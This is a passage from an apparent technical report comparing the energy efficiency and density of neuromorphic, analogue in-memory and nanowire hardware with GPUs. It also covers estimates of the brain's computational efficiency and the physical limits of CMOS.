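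The flash array holds more weights per mm² than HERMES, but its lead is smaller than the two density figures suggest. The HERMES figure is based on the area of the whole 144 mm² chip, while the flash figure is based only on the circuits the array needs, which occupy an estimated 5 mm². Counting only the equivalent circuits in HERMES gives it about 100,000 weights per mm² and narrows the gap from about 175-fold to 50-fold.

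Even so, the flash array could hold the example model of 100 billion weights in about 20,000 mm² of silicon, the area of 25 H100s. Loihi 2 chips would need the area of 230 H100s, though they would store the weights at higher precision. The memory occupies about 0.25 mm² of the flash array's 5 mm², and converters, drivers and control circuits take up nearly all the rest. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink those circuits considerably in a future version.

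This helps explain why engineers disagree about what limits analogue chips. Katti and colleagues blame HERMES's limits on variable devices and low weight density and call the converters secondary, while other engineers see converters as the main problem. Memory takes up about 34 of the 41 mm² used for computing in HERMES, so denser memory would help a great deal. The flash array's memory is already so dense that any further gain has to come from the surrounding circuits.

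Stacking raises capacity more than speed. Only one tier in each of the prototype's four stacks computes at a time, so each 360-nanosecond step uses about half a million of the 24 million weights. Using every weight once takes 48 steps, or about 17 microseconds.

Narayanan and colleagues tested accuracy with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights. It correctly classified 95.96 per cent of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 96.39 per cent in software. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 79.8 per cent in software to 76.57 per cent. The loss was about seven times larger on the harder task, and generating text is harder still. The array's precision is equivalent to three- to four-bit weights. Many language models still work with 4-bit weights, but digital rounding is the same on every chip, whereas the array's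 errors vary from device to device. The 4.1 per cent error was measured on artificial data in which 90 per cent of the inputs were zero, and data with fewer zeros could give a different result.

Analogue chips have little or no energy advantage over a GPU running at full load. An H100 at its 8-bit peak uses about 0.35 pJ per operation, compared with 0.24 pJ for the flash array. HERMES reaches 0.10 pJ only in its fast, low-precision mode, and Katti and colleagues' figures imply 0.40 pJ in its precise mode. The analogue chips would do far better against a GPU that fetches each weight to process a single token. On the memory figures given earlier, fetching a 4-bit weight from HBM takes 14 to 47 pJ, while the flash array already holds the weight and uses about 0.5 pJ for the multiply-add. The 0.5 pJ figure excludes the energy needed to carry results between thousands of arrays.

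The digital chip in the last row challenges the case for analogue computing. It also computes inside its memory, but it uses ordinary logic and is faster, more accurate and apparently more efficient than the analogue designs. However, its SRAM, like the on-chip memory of Cerebras and Groq, takes up too much space to hold a large model, and the energy figure excludes the energy needed to reload weights.

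Other groups are working on precision. Nanjing University's *NJU team develops record-breaking analog in-memory chip with highest computational precision* claims a record for the field and lists low accuracy and limited stability as the field's remaining problems. NetEase reports Peking University's claim that a resistive-memory chip, published in October 2025, matches digital accuracy and has 100 to 1,000 times the throughput and energy efficiency of leading GPUs. The task was to detect radio signals sent through many antennas at once, which involves matrix problems quite unlike those in a language model.

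### The phase-change chip that beat an A100

In July 2026, another Peking University team and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) in *Science*. In the abstract, they claim a speed 50 to 478 times that of a system built on NVIDIA's A100. News reports, including Chik's *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (2026), put the larger number in their headlines.

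The task was to reconstruct the folded surface of a patient's brain from noisy scans. The program starts with a simple closed surface and moves its points until they fit the brain's white and grey matter, without tearing the surface or making holes in it. A small neural network, f, calculates how fast each point x should move:

dx/dt = f(x)

The computer solves this equation in small steps of length Δt. Longer steps save time but introduce errors, so conventional hardware tries a step, checks the error and tries again. Each step needs four evaluations of the network, and all the intermediate values must move between memory and processor.

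The chip uses drift, normally a defect, to set the step length. Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) explains that conductance changes predictably within a certain time window. According to Maier's *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (2026), the chip writes a conductance that represents a candidate Δt and lets the device drift, so that physical relaxation replaces much of the digital search. If the error is still too large, the chip rewrites the device and lets it drift again. Other phase-change devices hold the network's weights at up to 16 levels and do the matrix multiplications.

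The chip is made with a 40-nanometre process, several generations older than the A100's. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that the chip's arrays occupy 0.28 mm² and its clock runs at only 50 MHz. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds at the strictest error tolerance. The chip was 3.8 to 36 times faster than specialised chips for the same kind of problem and used 12 to 25 times less power.

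According to Maier's account of the full paper, the same method took between 1.8 and 21 seconds on an A100 GPU, depending on the tolerance. The new system took 426 milliseconds at the strictest tolerance and 3.8 milliseconds at a very loose one. These times imply a speedup of about 50 times at the strict setting and about 475 times at the loose one, so the headline figure almost certainly comes from the least accurate reconstruction. The team combined hardware measurements with simulations to get the total times.

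A GPU is poorly suited to this job. The network's largest weight matrix is 128 by 128, and multiplying it by a vector takes about 33,000 FLOP. At its peak rate, an A100 could do that for 100,000 surface points in about 10 microseconds. A run of several seconds therefore suggests that the GPU spends most of its time moving intermediate values, starting small operations and waiting for error checks.

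A language model has no step length to search for, so the drift circuit would be of no use. Its matrices are also much larger, and a model of 100 billion weights would need about six million arrays of 128 by 128. GPUs are also most efficient at multiplying large matrices. Even within its own field, Maier concludes, the speedup is confined to one integration step and one geometry pipeline. The power saving was measured against other specialised chips, so it does not give the energy saved relative to the GPU.

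In *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies*, Mehonic, Ielmini and colleagues (2024) treat low-power devices and data centres as partly separate problems and caution that a method that suits one may not scale to the other.

### How a nanowire network computes

A crossbar's regular wiring lets engineers reach any device by choosing its row and column. They can't do this in a nanowire network, because its wires settle at random. Rager and Webster describe two ways signals change the network. In reweighting, a voltage grows or breaks a thin metal filament where two wires cross, which strengthens or weakens the junction. In rewiring, a strong current breaks a wire, and metal ions can later migrate across the gap and reconnect it.

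No one can set millions of random junctions to chosen values, so experimenters leave the network as it is and train only the program that reads its output, a method called reservoir computing. *Toward bio-inspired information processing with networks of nano-scale switching elements* (Konkoli and Wendin, 2013) illustrates this with a bucket of water. A signal disturbs the water, the ripples interfere, and a camera records the pattern. A simple program, the only part that is trained, can then identify the signal from the pattern.

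In a nanowire network, electrodes measure voltages x₁, x₂ and so on at several points. The readout multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training means finding the weights that bring y closest to the right answer, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

A small example shows why a fixed network can help. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 only when they differ. No weighted sum of a and b gives the correct output in all four cases. But if the network also produces a signal proportional to the product a·b, the readout can calculate a + b − 2ab, which is correct in all four cases. The network has to be non-linear to supply such products. Its junctions also respond to past signals, so the network keeps traces of earlier inputs, which helps with speech and other sequences.

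The evidence from hardware is limited to small tasks. Rager and Webster report that nanowire networks used as reservoirs have recognised images, and that networks combined with a crossbar have recognised images and speech. They also report that in one image test, a nanowire network outperformed a system whose internal states do not change. Much of the other early evidence came from simulation. Konkoli and Wendin describe software networks of 5 to 40 nodes that learned to distinguish a sawtooth wave from a square wave.

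A reservoir's learning capacity also grows with the size of its readout, not the number of its junctions. With 100 measured voltages and ten possible answers, the system has 1,000 trainable weights, even if the network contains 160 million junctions. A language model with 160 million weights could learn far more, because training can adjust all of them.

### Training a device through an imperfect model

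Physics-aware training, which Wright and colleagues introduced in 2022, can train more than the readout. It runs the forward pass on the real device and the backward pass on a digital model of it, because signals don't run backwards through a physical device.

A computer sends the device an input along with adjustable control signals and measures the output. It calculates the error in the measured output, uses the digital model to estimate how each control signal affected the error, and adjusts the signals slightly to reduce it. Then it repeats the process.

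Physics-aware training can correct for an inaccurate digital model by measuring the device's real output, provided that the model gets the direction of each adjustment right. Suppose a device multiplies its input by 1.1θ, where θ is a control setting, but the model leaves out the 1.1. If the input is 1 and the desired output is 2.2, the right setting is θ = 2. Training on the model alone would give θ = 2.2, and the real device would produce 2.42. Physics-aware training starts from θ = 1, where the device produces 1.1, an error of 1.1. The model's gradient is 1, so a step size of one half raises θ to 1.55. The next two outputs are 1.71 and 1.98, and θ approaches 2.

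Rager and Webster report that physics-aware training has enabled crystals and microphones to classify images and sounds, with faster and more energy-efficient inference than on GPUs. They expect nanowires to become suitable for this method once researchers understand them better. But the method needs a digital model of the network, and elsewhere in the same paper they argue that simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible. An approximate model may be enough, but its gradients could become useless in a network where one broken filament redirects current through thousands of other junctions.

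The other objection concerns energy. Rager and Webster write that the finished device no longer needs the external computer. It doesn't need the gradient calculation, but if the learned parameters are control signals, some memory still has to store and apply them whenever the device runs. With billions of parameters, this would bring back much of the data movement the network was supposed to avoid.

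### Control problems and the claim of ready scaling

Rager and Webster list five advances that researchers need before they can train a network's junctions directly. One is more working input and output ports. Konkoli and Wendin show why this is difficult. In their simulated cube of 27 nodes, they read all 23 internal nodes that had no input or ground connection, but they concede that contacts deep inside a real self-assembled device would be very hard to reach. Another advance is better interfaces, since an image has to be converted into a set of changing voltages before the network can process it.

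The materials also need both short-term and long-term memory. Existing networks have mostly short-term memory, which suits a reservoir but would let trained weights fade. Researchers also need models of how junctions conduct and switch at scale, and physics-aware training depends on these models. Finally, they need to understand the effect of "criticality", the balance point between resistance so high that signals die out and resistance so low that one signal can set off an avalanche through the whole network. Rager and Webster write that networks process information best between these extremes, but acknowledge that the link between criticality and intelligence is unclear.

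The claim that trainable networks would be "readily scalable" rests partly on a density of 10⁷ junctions per mm², about a seventh of the A100's transistor density. Even if that figure is right, it does not fully support the claim, because it includes any junctions that cannot be controlled.

A nanowire network gives much less control over its individual junctions than a crossbar gives over its devices. The table's device has 160 million junctions on a square about 4 mm wide. If electrodes sat every 50 micrometres around its edge, there would be 320 of them, one for every 500,000 junctions. Doubling the width would quadruple the junctions but only double the electrodes, so control would get worse as the network grew. A crossbar with 512 rows and 512 columns needs only 1,024 wires to reach each of its 262,144 devices individually.

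Engineers could also place electrodes underneath the network. At a spacing of 10 micrometres, the same device would have 160,000 electrodes, or one per 1,000 junctions. But making and connecting such a grid takes the precise lithography that self-assembly was meant to avoid, and the chip would also need converters for the signals. With these added, the cheap drop of wires would be a small part of the device's cost.

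Random wiring also prevents companies from copying a trained model from one nanowire network to another. A company can train one model and load the same weights onto a million GPUs, but no two nanowire networks are alike, so each would need its own training or calibration. Rager and Webster see tolerance of imperfect manufacturing as an advantage. It may be one for a cheap sensor, but a data centre running one model on thousands of chips would have to train or calibrate each chip separately.

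Nanowire networks have no density advantage over other brain-inspired hardware. The IBM and Micron array already holds 4.8 million individually programmed weights per mm², about half the nanowires' junction density. Its flash memory alone, without the surrounding circuits, holds close to 100 million per mm², or ten times the nanowires' density.

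## Working out how much energy could be saved in principle

The energy a brain-inspired chip could save depends on how much of its network stays inactive and how much energy each remaining operation needs. Theorists have estimated the inactive share from the structure of algorithms, and the energy per operation from the brain and the physics of transistors.

### Energy that follows activity

In *A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms* (2025, revised March 2026), Aimone asks what an ideal neuromorphic machine could do better than an ideal conventional one. He works at Sandia National Laboratories, which runs Hala Point.

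He describes a neuromorphic program as a graph. Its points are neurons, which hold the weights and do all the computing, and its lines are synapses, which carry either a spike or nothing. This "algorithm graph" stays the same while the program runs. The "activity trace" records which neurons update their state and which synapses carry a spike at each time step. One graph can produce very different traces, depending on the input.

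The time and space a program needs depend on the graph of its operations. If a program has W operations and the longest chain that must run in order has length D, a conventional machine with p processors needs roughly W/p + D steps. An ideal neuromorphic machine has separate hardware for every neuron and synapse, so it needs about D steps, but a conventional machine with enough processors can get close to D too. For one layer of a neural network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, Aimone's method gives D = 3, because the machine must multiply every input by its weights, then add up the products, then apply a non-linear function. The neuromorphic machine finishes in three steps but needs a million physical synapses, and a million ordinary processors would be just as fast. Aimone concludes that neuromorphic designs have no general advantage in time or space over an ideal parallel machine.

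Real chips, whose neurons share circuits, fall short of this ideal. In the worst case, each step on Loihi 2 takes 8,192 turns.

Energy is different because it depends on the trace. In Aimone's model, a conventional machine uses energy for every operation and memory access in its schedule. An event-driven machine uses energy in proportion to the number of neuron updates and of spikes that cross synapses. With S synapses and T time steps, spikes can make at most S × T crossings. Aimone proves that if the crossings grow more slowly than S × T, and neuron updates stay in proportion to the crossings, then the event-driven machine's energy also grows more slowly than S × T, and so more slowly than a dense schedule's.

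A low but constant level of activity doesn't meet this condition. If 1 per cent of the synapses are active at every step, the machine handles a hundredth of the possible crossings, whatever the size of the network. A chip that uses 100 times as much energy per operation would cancel that fixed saving. Leaky neurons can also violate the requirement on updates, because Loihi 2 normally has to update each one at every step, even when no spikes arrive.

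Programs that settle towards an answer can meet both requirements. Suppose an engineer simulates heat spreading through a mesh of a million points for 1,000 steps. A conventional schedule updates every point at every step, a billion updates in total. An event-driven schedule updates only the points that are still changing. If their number halves every 50 steps, the total is about 73 million updates, a 14-fold saving. Running the simulation for 2,000 steps doubles the conventional total but adds almost nothing to the event-driven one, so the saving rises to about 28-fold.

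Aimone expects similar benefits for graph searches, in which activity spreads outwards in a wave, and for programs that draw many random samples from the same structure. Recurrent neural networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves, could also benefit if they fire rarely and most of their connections are local. Conventional computers can skip inactive points too, but they have to do extra work to track which ones to skip.

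Ordinary neural-network layers do not meet the condition. A dense layer connects every input to every output, so if a constant share of its inputs is active, its energy use grows as fast as the number of connections. GPUs also perform best on such layers. A language model reuses the same layers for each token, which suits hardware that stores the weights permanently, but reusing a synapse saves no energy if every token activates it.

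Engineers could redesign the network instead of copying it. Aimone suggests limiting the number of connections per neuron or training the network so that activity becomes sparser as it grows. He considers it an open question whether recurrent networks with these properties can compete on performance. Katti and colleagues cite a bolder proposal by Izhikevich, who uses spikes and look-up tables to imitate language-model networks and claims a 10,000-fold reduction in computational resources. A saving of that size at equal quality would outweigh every other factor in this comparison, but a lower operation count doesn't establish how much energy a working machine would use.

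Aimone's results also leave out the constants that determine whether a purchase makes sense. He doesn't model the precision of each operation, the distance each spike travels or the energy a particular chip uses. These need a separate calculation.

### A break-even rule for spikes

Consider a dense layer with M connections. A GPU does M multiply-adds, one per connection, each using energy E_dense. A spiking version runs for T time steps, and a share r of the input neurons fires at each step. Every spike causes one synaptic operation at each of its connections, so the layer performs r × T × M operations, each using energy E_spike. It saves energy only if:

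r × T < E_dense ÷ E_spike

The product r × T is the average number of spikes each neuron sends per input. At a rounded 1 pJ per FLOP, an A100 uses about 2 pJ per 16-bit multiply-add, while Hala Point uses about 7 pJ per synaptic operation. Hala Point therefore uses less energy only if each neuron sends fewer than about 0.29 spikes per input (2 ÷ 7) on average. If the layer runs for four steps, that means fewer than about 7 per cent of its neurons can fire at each step, on average.

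The number of steps matters because a simple spike carries little information. A neuron that can fire at most once per step can signal only five values in four steps, from no spikes to four. Matching the 16 values of a 4-bit number takes 15 steps, which lowers the limit on the share of neurons firing to about 2 per cent per step. Loihi 2's graded spikes each carry a whole number, so a layer could need only one step, with up to 29 per cent of its neurons firing.

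Better GPUs lower the limit. The next table uses the peak speeds given earlier and keeps Hala Point at 7 pJ. The 2,000-watt power draw for NVIDIA's Rubin is an assumption chosen only for illustration.

| GPU | Energy per multiply-add (pJ) | Maximum spikes per neuron | Maximum share firing per step, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 2 | 0.29 | 7% |
| H100, 8-bit | 0.7 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Rubin, 4-bit, assumed 2,000 W | 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.3% |

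If Rubin drew 1,000 or 3,000 watts instead, the last figure would be about 0.1 or 0.4 per cent. The comparison also puts the spiking chip at some disadvantage, because Hala Point's figure is for 8-bit values. If a 4-bit version used a quarter of the energy, about 1.1 per cent of neurons could fire per step.

The handwritten-digit test that Rager and Webster used to convert spikes into FLOP corresponds to 0.2 spikes per neuron. At that rate, an A100 would use 1.4 times as much energy as a spiking network with Hala Point's energy per operation, but an H100 at 8 bits would use half as much as the spiking network.

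A more efficient spiking chip could fire more spikes and still save energy. Katti and colleagues list IBM's TrueNorth, unveiled in 2014, at 400 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 2.5 pJ each. With that figure, the limit would be 0.8 spikes per neuron against the A100 and 0.28 against the H100. TrueNorth shows that a simple spiking operation can take less energy than Hala Point's average, though a machine with hundreds of chips also needs energy to move spikes between them.

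GPUs can also skip some work. If a model works equally well with structured sparsity, the H100 needs half the energy for the layer, which halves the number of spikes a spiking chip can use without consuming more energy than the GPU. To save energy, the spiking chip therefore needs to exploit more inactivity than a GPU can.

### Adding memory, batching and idle power

The rule so far assumes that the GPU's weights are already beside its arithmetic units. If one fetch from memory serves B tokens, the energy per multiply-add becomes:

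E_dense = E_arithmetic + E_fetch ÷ B

Fetching an 8-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes 28 to 93 pJ on the figures given earlier. The spiking chip keeps the weight on the chip but reads it again for every spike, so it gains nothing from handling many users together. For an H100 at 8 bits and Hala Point at 7 pJ, the rule gives these results:

| Tokens per fetch (B) | GPU energy per multiply-add (pJ) | Maximum spikes per neuron | Maximum share firing per step, T = 4 |
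|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29–94 | 4–13 | no limit |
| 16 | 2.5–6.5 | 0.35–0.93 | 9–23% |
| 64 | 1.1–2.2 | 0.16–0.31 | 4–8% |
| 256 | 0.8–1.1 | 0.12–0.15 | 3–4% |

With one token per fetch, the spiking chip would at least match the GPU even if every neuron fired at all four steps. Almost all of that advantage is gone with 256 tokens per fetch. The table slightly favours the spiking chip because the H100's arithmetic figure comes from its total rated power, which already includes some power for memory.

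When each fetch of the weights serves only one token, the energy advantage of brain-inspired chips comes from keeping the weights on the chip. A conventional processor with enough on-chip memory would have the same advantage.

Idle power reduces the possible savings. Hala Point has room for about 20 billion weights at 8 bits. If it drew 1,000 watts even when no neurons fired, as in the earlier illustration, that would be 50 nanowatts per weight. With steps of one millisecond, roughly the length of a biological spike, four steps would use 200 pJ per weight before any synaptic operations. An A100 uses 2 pJ for a multiply-add. The steps would have to be shorter than 10 microseconds for the idle energy alone to fall below the GPU's total.

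Very sparse networks therefore benefit only if the chip also runs faster or switches off unused circuits. GPUs waste power too. If an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed but still draws full power, it uses 1.75 pJ per multiply-add instead of 0.7, and the spiking chip's limit rises from 0.10 to 0.25 spikes per neuron.

### How efficient the brain is

To compare the brain with a GPU, a forecaster needs to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does. For Open Philanthropy's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to make this estimate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted the estimate to help it forecast advanced AI.

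The "mechanistic" method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Carlsmith finds it plausible that this takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The synapse count, firing rates and FLOP conversions used earlier give a similar range, from 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The "functional" method starts with a part of the brain that programs can already imitate to some extent, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives it less weight, since the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. The "limit" method uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of erasing information to set an upper bound. He only briefly discusses the fourth method, which starts from how much information moves around the brain.

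Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He cautions that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates and that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses 0.02 picojoules (pJ) per FLOP, which makes it 50 times as efficient as the A100, which uses 1 pJ. At 10¹³ FLOP/s the brain would use 2 pJ and be half as efficient as the A100, and at 10¹⁷ it would be 5,000 times as efficient. The same calculation for other systems gives the brain's advantage over each one at each estimate. A number below 1 means that the brain is less efficient.

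| System | Energy per FLOP (pJ) | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 1 | 0.5× | 50× | 5,000× |
| H100, 16-bit | 0.7 | 0.35× | 35× | 3,500× |
| H100, 8-bit | 0.35 | 0.18× | 18× | 1,750× |
| Rubin, 4-bit, assumed 2,000 W | 0.04 | 0.02× | 2× | 200× |
| Colossus, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 3.8 | 1.9× | 190× | 19,000× |

On the middle estimate, the brain's lead in energy efficiency falls from 50-fold over the A100 to about twofold over Rubin. Most of that change comes from using lower-precision numbers, so it depends on whether a 4-bit operation is comparable to one of the brain's. It may be, since several estimates put the precision of the brain's operations at around 4 bits. The Colossus row shows a larger lead for the brain because it counts the whole facility's energy use and assumes that the chips spend much of their time waiting.

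These ratios are a rough ceiling on what engineers could gain by matching the brain, not the saving a brain-inspired chip would deliver on today's models. Carlsmith's figures describe how much computation would be enough to match the brain's abilities. A better program might need less, in which case the brain uses more energy per necessary FLOP than the ratios imply. Some of the brain's efficiency may also come from its algorithms, and a chip that copies its hardware but runs a language model wouldn't gain that part.

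Memory could also matter more than FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units in use, a condition GPUs don't meet during decode. His range therefore can't show whether a particular computer could do what a brain does.

### How far ordinary transistors could go

Brain-inspired chips also have to compete with future GPUs, so the limits of ordinary transistors matter. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most FLOP that such chips could ever perform per joule. CMOS is the transistor technology behind nearly all digital chips. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

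E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch per FLOP. Each of these transistors charges one wire. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

Ho and colleagues estimated N by starting with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch, N is 30, but control circuits and other overheads could raise it to 3,000. They let V range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

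This example uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. With Q at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and N at 300, switching uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Wires about 50 nanometres long, charged to about 0.24 volts, use roughly the same energy. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP.

Ho and colleagues instead sampled many combinations from the ranges, including some in which wires or transistors use far more energy. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, or 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP. They assume that the energy of a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit FLOP would take 16 times as much. At 16 bits, their estimate allows a 207-fold improvement over the H100. One standard deviation is about a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

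At 4 bits and an assumed 2,000 watts, Rubin would still be about 190 times below the limit, hardly closer than the H100. Its narrower format raises its FLOP count, but the calculation already includes a 16-fold gain for the move from 16 bits to 4. If efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, conventional chips would take about 18 years to improve 207-fold.

Katti and colleagues give a much higher floor of around 100 femtojoules (0.1 pJ) per operation. They cite, among other sources, Ho and colleagues, who estimate only 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. The digital in-memory chip in IBM and Micron's comparison already uses 16 femtojoules per operation, so 100 can't be a general floor. A forecaster who made this mistake would conclude that 16-bit GPUs can improve only sevenfold beyond the H100, which would make a switch to new hardware look far more urgent.

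On these estimates, ordinary transistors could also become more energy-efficient than the brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, its energy use per FLOP is about 95 times the 4-bit limit, and if it performs 10¹⁷, the two are about equal. Matching the brain's energy use per operation therefore doesn't seem to physically require brain-inspired hardware.

However, the calculation includes only the short wires around the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading from external memory uses about 5 pJ per bit, or 20 pJ for a 4-bit weight. A multiply-add at the limit would use about 0.0004 pJ, so each fetched weight would have to be used for almost 50,000 tokens before arithmetic used as much energy as memory. If arithmetic approaches its limit and memory doesn't improve with it, keeping weights beside the circuits that use them becomes more valuable.

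The limit also leaves out several brain-inspired designs, because Ho and colleagues exclude analogue logic, in-memory computing and reversible circuits from its definition. Reversible circuits recover energy that would otherwise be lost as heat at every switch. A digital spiking chip still switches transistors and charges wires for each operation, so similar limits should apply to its energy per operation, but it can reduce the number of operations.

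### Stacking chips in three dimensions

Communication takes more energy as a flat chip grows, because signals travel farther. In 2022, Kwabena Boahen proposed shortening those distances with three-dimensional chips modelled on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs.

Katti and colleagues use his work to compare how energy would rise with the number of computing units, N. They give roughly N³ for a machine with separate memory, N² for memory spread among the computing units, and close to N^(3/2) for stacked memory with sparse signals. With ten times as many units, energy would rise about 1,000-fold in the first design, 100-fold in the second and 32-fold in the third. These exponents don't account for the starting energy of each design, so a buyer can't use them alone to work out which one uses less at a given size.

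The N^(3/2) figure depends on some synapses being inactive, as well as on stacking. A fully connected network of N neurons has about N² synapses. If every synapse carried signals, and each signal used some minimum energy, total energy would rise at least as fast as N². For energy to grow only as N^(3/2), the share of active synapses has to fall by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in neurons. This is a special case of the condition Aimone derived.

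Heat also limits how much power each layer of a stacked chip can use. An A100 gives off roughly 0.4 watts per square millimetre. Without coolant between the layers, a stack of 100 such layers would give off about 40 watts per square millimetre of its top surface. To keep the heat at the A100's level, each layer would have to use a hundredth of the power. Dense matrix multiplication, which keeps most circuits working at once, would therefore gain less from stacking than a network in which most units are inactive at any moment.

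### Is the brain already near the limit?

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, which at this minimum would be enough to erase some 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is enough energy for about seven million erasures per FLOP.

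By that standard, the brain seems far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, says he expects the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along its output fibre, the axon, to be very far from the theoretical limit. He finds other biological processes, such as protein synthesis, very efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, also thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes close to Landauer's limit.

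Jacob Cannell takes a different view in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a device of its size. If so, there would be much less room for hardware to improve after AI reached human level, and efficient AI hardware would have to become more like the brain.

The Landauer minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) per bit applies to a switch that gives the wrong answer almost half the time. Cannell calculates that reducing the error rate to 1 per cent takes about 0.1 eV and that very reliable switching takes about 1 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

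Cannell applies the same reasoning to wires. If a signal loses about 1 eV for each nanometre it travels, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules, close to the value in real chips. Given the brain's total wiring and an average of 10 bits per second, reliable signalling would need about one watt. He estimates that synapses would add between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. This treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier with up to 8-bit precision, which needs roughly 100,000 charged particles to keep random noise small enough. He assumes that the brain spends about 10 watts on computation, which would be roughly ten times the minimum.

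Cannell also compares the brain with a GPU running a network of the same size. By his estimate of the energy used by wires, moving 10¹⁵ bits of weights three centimetres takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain leaves its weights in place and sends only the neurons' outputs, which are about 10,000 times fewer. This is a good argument for keeping memory near computation, but the 300-kilowatt figure applies only if the GPU uses each weight once per fetch. Cannell notes that about 1,000 GPUs could hold such a network and run 1,000 copies of it together, which would spread the energy used to move the weights across the copies.

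The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the laws of physics set none of these energy requirements. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analogue one. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, and superconducting wires could carry signals without resistance. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional machines, which lose the energy of each switching operation as heat, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently.

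That concession settles the argument about fundamental limits but not the one about practical machines. Ho and colleagues also assume that every switch loses its energy, yet they allow much more improvement than Cannell does. Much of the difference comes from their estimates for wires. Using their capacitance for today's wires, charging one millimetre to 1 volt takes about 200 femtojoules, which is near Cannell's estimate. But the energy falls with the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it would be about 2 femtojoules, whereas Cannell gives 10. The most optimistic capacitance they consider would reduce it to 0.2 femtojoules. Their lower bounds may be unachievable, but Cannell's figure for wires isn't a firm limit even for conventional electronics.

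Other objections appeared in 2023 in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong thread that offered money for serious reviews of his claims. One commenter pointed out that a single spike releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse and moves thousands of ions across membranes, and that the cell then has to pump them all back. The commenter doubted that such a process could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the most efficient one. Cannell replied that besides passing on one bit, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it, adjusts it during learning and amplifies the signal, and that an analogue device needs many particles to do this precisely. The commenter objected that this didn't explain why the job should require so many particles.

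The disagreement is about what a synapse has to compute. Cannell's estimate of its energy is plausible if it performs an 8-bit analogue multiplication, but if a simpler digital operation would serve the same purpose, the brain is wasteful. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks have needed about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and he cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. He concedes that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits. In his model, energy rises exponentially with precision, so the estimate depends heavily on how many high-precision synapses the brain has.

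Evidence that biological parts can't improve also wouldn't settle how much energy could be saved. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* describes the view that axons may already be about as small as physics allows. That would limit how many neurons evolution could fit into a skull, but it doesn't set a limit for transistors, which don't have to pump ions or keep a cell alive.

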